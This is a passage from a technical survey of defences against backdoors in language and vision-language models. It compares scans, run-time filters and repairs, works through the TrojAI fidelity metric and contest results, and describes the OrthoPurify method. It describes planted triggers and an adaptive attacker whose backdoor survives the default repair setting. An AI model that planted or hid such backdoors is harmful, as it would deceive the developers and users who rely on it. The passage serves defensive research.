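- **Latency.** Nobody has to wait while a scan runs. With CleanGen, every user waits about 30% longer for every answer.
- **Protection.** The single-token scan covers only triggers of one token, and only if the developer recognises the target response. CleanGen doesn't depend on the trigger at all, but it does nothing for anyone who runs the same weights without it.

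A scan that finds a backdoor lets the developer reject the model and spend no more compute on defending it. A run-time defence has to work on every query, and one miss may be enough for the attack to succeed.

The table compares the main families.

| Defence | Access needed | When the cost falls | What it misses | Effect on utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | The fine-tuning data | Once per dataset | Backdoors already in the weights, ordinary-looking poison | Small if it removes few good examples |
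| ONION | Prompts | Every query | Many sentence, style and length triggers | Accuracy fell by 6 to 29 points in Mo and colleagues' tests |
| BEAT | Prompts and text answers | Every query | Backdoors that don't affect refusals | Blocks some ordinary prompts |
| Defensive demonstrations | Prompts and a few clean examples | Every query | Some triggers, about half the time | From a 1-point gain to a 9-point loss in accuracy |
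| CleanGen | Next-token probabilities, control over the answer, a second model | Every query, plus constant memory use | Target responses that the second model also finds plausible | Very small in tests |
| Scan | Usually the weights, sometimes only next-token probabilities | Once per checkpoint | Depends on the method: long or topic-based triggers, or responses without fixed wording | None |
| Repair by training | Weights and suitable data | Once per checkpoint | Backdoors that behave differently from what the repair expects | From none to severe |
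| Repair by editing | Weights, plus a trigger, a clean base model or example backdoors, depending on the method | Once per checkpoint, sometimes after long preparation | Backdoors outside the neurons or directions it edits | Often small, but severe with the wrong settings |

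## Measuring whether a repair keeps both protection and utility

A repair can leave the backdoor working, damage the model, or do both at once. The TrojAI programme combined protection and utility in one score, fidelity. For language models, it measured clean utility by accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × MMLU_after / MMLU_before

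Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95 to 0.10, and MMLU accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.60. The repair has removed 89.5% of the ASR and kept 92.3% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is about 0.83.

Very different repairs can get this score. The table compares three of them on the same model. The last column assumes that an attacker gets ten independent tries.

| ASR after | MMLU after | Fidelity | Chance of at least one successful attack |
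|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 65% |
| 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.537 | 0.83 | 0% |

A developer needs to see both numbers to choose a repair. If her model can run commands on a server, she would probably want the third repair, despite the loss of accuracy. For a model that only suggests film titles, she might prefer the second.

The score is also too high for ruined models. Guessing on MMLU gives an accuracy of 0.25, so a repair that replaced all the weights with random numbers would still retain 0.25/0.65 = 38% of the accuracy. Because it would also remove the backdoor, its fidelity would be 0.38.

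Other evaluations use other formulas. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest in repairing backdoored language models, ranked teams by the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation, but its *Tasks and Application Scenarios* gives the score as utility minus ASR. If mitigation means 1 − ASR, the repair in the worked example scores 0.73 by the geometric mean and 0.50 by subtraction, so scores from different evaluations aren't comparable.

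### The cost of repairing clean models

A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so TrojAI sets the ASR term of the formula to 1. Fidelity is then the share of MMLU accuracy that the model keeps. An unchanged model scores 1, and any loss of accuracy lowers the score.

This cost matters a lot if few downloads have backdoors. Suppose a model is worth $100,000 to the developer's business, a repair destroys 2% of that value, and one download in a thousand has a backdoor. Each repair costs her $2,000. If a repair prevents 90% of the harm H that a backdoor would do, it saves her an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × H per download. Repairing every download is worthwhile only if H is above $2.2 million.

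If she first scans her downloads with a tool that catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, she would repair only about 1.1% of them. The average cost falls to $22 per download, and the repairs pay for themselves once H is above about $27,000. The 1% false-positive rate is optimistic, given how few clean models researchers have tested. She could also reject a flagged model and download another.

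Average fidelity can't show whether every model should be repaired, because it leaves out how much harm a backdoor does. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, doing nothing gives an average fidelity of 0.999, while a repair that removes every backdoor but always reduces MMLU accuracy by 2% gives 0.98.

Some repairs reduce accuracy by far more than 2%. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI's repair round for image classifiers, clean models were only 51% accurate after simple weight pruning, but 98% accurate with a method that corrected their activations as they ran.

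### TrojAI's repair round for language models

The programme held one repair round for language models. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a hidden test set of 21 models, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The test teams aimed for ASRs of about 50%, 80% and 95%, and put the triggers at random places in the prompts. Entrants could practise on two models, one clean and one backdoored. Their software then had an hour of computing time per model and no access to the test prompts.

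Reese and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard, with results up to late December 2024. These are five of its seven entries.

| Entry | Average ASR after | Average MMLU after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| NIST's example software | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest ASR | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Lowest fidelity | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

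These are poor results. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and 9 were clean. Software that returned every model unchanged would have scored 0 on each backdoored model and 1 on each clean one, for an average of 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored lower. If the best entry did not damage the clean models, its average fidelity on the backdoored ones was only about 0.16.

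The entry with the lowest ASR still left backdoors working 41% of the time, and it reduced the models' MMLU scores to the level of guessing. More computing time didn't reliably help, since the slowest entry, at about 54 minutes per model, also had the lowest fidelity.

The round shows how specialist teams fared on models whose triggers they didn't know. It predates several of the repairs described earlier, including DeCNIP, NEEDLE and ProtoPurify, so the results don't indicate how well those would do. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

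### Two ways to fail

A repair can also fail in opposite ways on different models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four older repairs on models that write text about an image. A visual trigger, such as a small patch of noise, made the models output "you have been hacked lol".

Two passes of clean fine-tuning on 1,000 examples left the attack success rate (ASR) above 83% for five of six attacks on a LLaVA model that wrote captions. On a Qwen3-VL model that answered questions, the same fine-tuning cut the ASR of one attack to 0.20% but made the model almost useless.

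The table applies the fidelity formula to some of the results. For captions, utility is CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people and can go above 100. For questions, utility is accuracy as a percentage. ANP is a method for finding and pruning neurons sensitive to the backdoor.

| Repair | Model and task | Trigger | ASR | Utility | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | LLaVA, captions | Noise patch | 99.4% → 98.4% | 121.5 → 134.6 | 0.01 |
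| Clean fine-tuning | Qwen3-VL, questions | Faint overlaid picture | 97.5% → 0.2% | 83.6 → 8.7 | 0.10 |
| Fine-pruning | LLaVA, captions | Noise patch | 99.4% → 0.6% | 121.5 → 129.1 | 1.06 |
| Fine-pruning | LLaVA, captions | Faint overlaid picture | 97.9% → 86.9% | 130.0 → 128.9 | 0.11 |
| ANP | LLaVA, questions | Patch, with the phrase inserted into a normal answer | 99.4% → 99.0% | 70.2 → 0.1 | 0.00 |

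In the first row, clean fine-tuning improved the captions but left the backdoor almost intact. A developer who could measure only clean utility would think this repair had gone very well. Fine-pruning worked on one backdoor and failed on another in the same kind of model, so a good result against one attack is little evidence that a defence will work against another. ANP ruined the model without removing the backdoor.

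Yang and colleagues adapted the older methods from work on image classifiers. They also used less clean data for ANP on Qwen3-VL than on LLaVA because ANP needed so much computation. The methods' original developers might have achieved better results.

### OrthoPurify

Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, is another repair by editing. It needs the original pretrained weights and, in the main tests, 64 clean examples:

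1. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights, which gives the update ΔW.
2. It trains a copy of the original on the clean examples for eight steps and subtracts the original again. This second update shows roughly how clean fine-tuning would move the weights.
3. For each weight matrix, it finds the ten strongest input directions in both updates and measures the angles between the two sets. At 0°, the updates share a direction. At 90°, the clean update has nothing like it.
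4. It collects the suspect directions with angles above 50° as the columns of a matrix D, and removes them from the update: W′ = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

In the team's experiments, most directions were within 30° of the clean update, but at least one was more than 70° away. Removing such directions cut the ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Each result comes from 512 test images, so the true ASR could be as high as about 0.6%.

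Utility usually stayed close to its level before the repair or improved, though in the worst of the 24 cases it fell from 70.2 to 61.4. A repair took 46 seconds on one RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, while clean fine-tuning took 25 minutes on two.

These are by far the best results in the study, but they cover a fairly narrow problem, since the main tests all used a visual trigger and one fixed phrase. Like ProtoPurify, the method can't deal with poisoned pre-training data, and it is still unclear whether the method would remove a text trigger that makes a language model write insecure code.

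Yang and colleagues also ran OrthoPurify on four clean models. It found directions to remove in all four, so finding them is not evidence of a backdoor. Utility rose in three models and fell from 71.0 to 66.9 in the fourth. The team calls the damage negligible and recommends the method as a routine precaution. A loss of nearly 6% in one of four models seems too large to justify routine use if backdoors are rare.

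### Why repairs damage models

Backdoors share weights with ordinary abilities. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues removed different sets of four directions from a backdoored LLaVA model whose trigger was a slight warping of the image. Removing either the four that least resembled clean fine-tuning or the four that most resembled it cut the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, but the model's CIDEr score, which measures caption quality, was 126 in the first case and only 110 in the second. The backdoor relied on both sets, so a poorly chosen repair could disable it by removing directions the model needs for ordinary tasks. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap between backdoors and refusals.

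A repair reduces utility more when the clean data doesn't match the model's task. When OrthoPurify used clean examples from the same image collection as the attacker's training data, one model's CIDEr score rose from 121 to 126. With photos from another collection, the score fell to 112, although the attack success rate was zero in both cases. Downstream developers will often have to use data from a different source than their supplier did.

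The hardest part is choosing how strong to make the repair. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about OrthoPurify and trains the backdoor to stay close to the directions of clean fine-tuning. The table shows the results for one model backdoored this way at different angle thresholds, where a lower threshold removes more directions.

| Threshold | ASR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.1% | 125.4 |
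| 50° (default) | 95.3% | 119.4 |
| 30° | 21.1% | 121.2 |
| 20° | 0% | 116.9 |

The team advises defenders to use the lowest threshold that preserves clean utility. A developer who accepts a loss of up to 5%, which means a CIDEr score of at least 119.1, would choose 30° and deploy a model whose backdoor works about one time in five. To remove the backdoor, she would have to accept a loss of almost 7%, and she could not tell from anything she can measure that the extra loss was worth it.

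### Why published results can look too good

Researchers measure the attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger they planted and usually count only one particular response as a success. In the OrthoPurify study, the output had to contain the whole target phrase, so a model that still produced all but the last word would have counted as repaired.

Most tests also use a familiar set of attacks. The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* covers eight attack strategies and seven defences in more than 200 experiments. This makes comparisons fairer, but developers can tune a new repair until it works on those eight attacks. Once the repair is published, an attacker can test a backdoor against it before releasing the model.

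The Anti-BAD Challenge used new models for its final phase, which helps expose this kind of tuning. Two entries from team DCL scored about 87 out of 100 overall in the development phase, but the team's final entry scored 63.6. On one multilingual task, the final entry scored 22.5, while a clean reference model scored 96.8. The leaderboard doesn't list a cause for the drop, which could also come from a software error.

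The contest still gave entrants more than a developer would have. During development, they could measure the ASR on poisoned examples. They also got three backdoored models for each task, according to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit*, so they could average the weights of models with potentially different backdoors. Averaging, a simple baseline, scored 81.2 overall. The final limit of 24 hours on one A100, set out in the *Competition Rules*, was more realistic.

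The winning entry scored 91.0, above the clean reference model's 87.5. The score combines task performance with ASR, so better task performance can make up for some remaining ASR. A higher score therefore doesn't mean the entry is safer than a model without a backdoor.

Utility tests tend to be narrow as well. CIDEr scores are higher for captions that match the style of the reference captions, so extra training on similar captions can raise the score without making the model better at anything else. MMLU doesn't test whether a model can write a long program, follow instructions through a long conversation or refuse a harmful request. Kim and colleagues tested refusals separately.

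Researchers also tend to test a model straight after the repair. Yang and colleagues then trained repaired models on new poisoned examples. Fifty examples were enough to bring back a high ASR after two of the older repairs, but the ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. This suggests that the older repairs had partly suppressed the backdoors without removing them.

### Testing a repair without the trigger

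A downstream developer can't calculate fidelity for her own model, because without the trigger she can't measure the ASR before or after the repair.

A downstream developer can measure utility, and should use her own tasks as well as a public benchmark. She should also include some long tasks and harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. It helps to compare the model's answers to the same questions before and after the repair. If 40 out of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time if the repair had made no real difference.

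A downstream developer can estimate protection by planting a test backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, repairing the copy and measuring the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR). This takes minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters and is a good way to find that a repair is too weak. She could also plant several test backdoors, using some to choose the repair's strength and keeping the others for the final test.

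A developer who plants a test backdoor before repairing a model learns less if the repair removes it than if it survives. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the repair removes the hidden backdoor. Suppose also that a repair that removes the hidden backdoor has a 95% chance of removing the test backdoor, and that a repair that leaves the hidden one in place has a 60% chance. If the test backdoor survives, the chance that the hidden one is gone falls to 11%. If the test backdoor is removed, the chance rises only to 61%. The 60% is a guess, but repairs have removed a planted backdoor and left the original working in both a retriever and a chat model.

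The test backdoor also has to be realistic. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that simple ways of planting backdoors often damage models so badly that nobody would deploy them, and make them easier to jailbreak. A careful attacker would avoid this damage, so the developer should check that her backdoored copy still works normally before she repairs it. She should discard the copy after the test.

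If a scan has found candidate triggers, a developer can use them to measure the attack success rate (ASR). As with adversarial training, a repair may disable only the candidates it was trained on, so she should hold some out for testing. This test still can't detect a second backdoor that the scan missed.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the suspicious part of the weight update remained after each repair. OrthoPurify left at most 17%, while the older methods left at least 93%. But OrthoPurify works by removing exactly this part, so the measure is biased in its favour. The measure is also a poor substitute for the ASR, because fine-pruning cut one backdoor's ASR to 0.6% but left most of the suspicious part in place.
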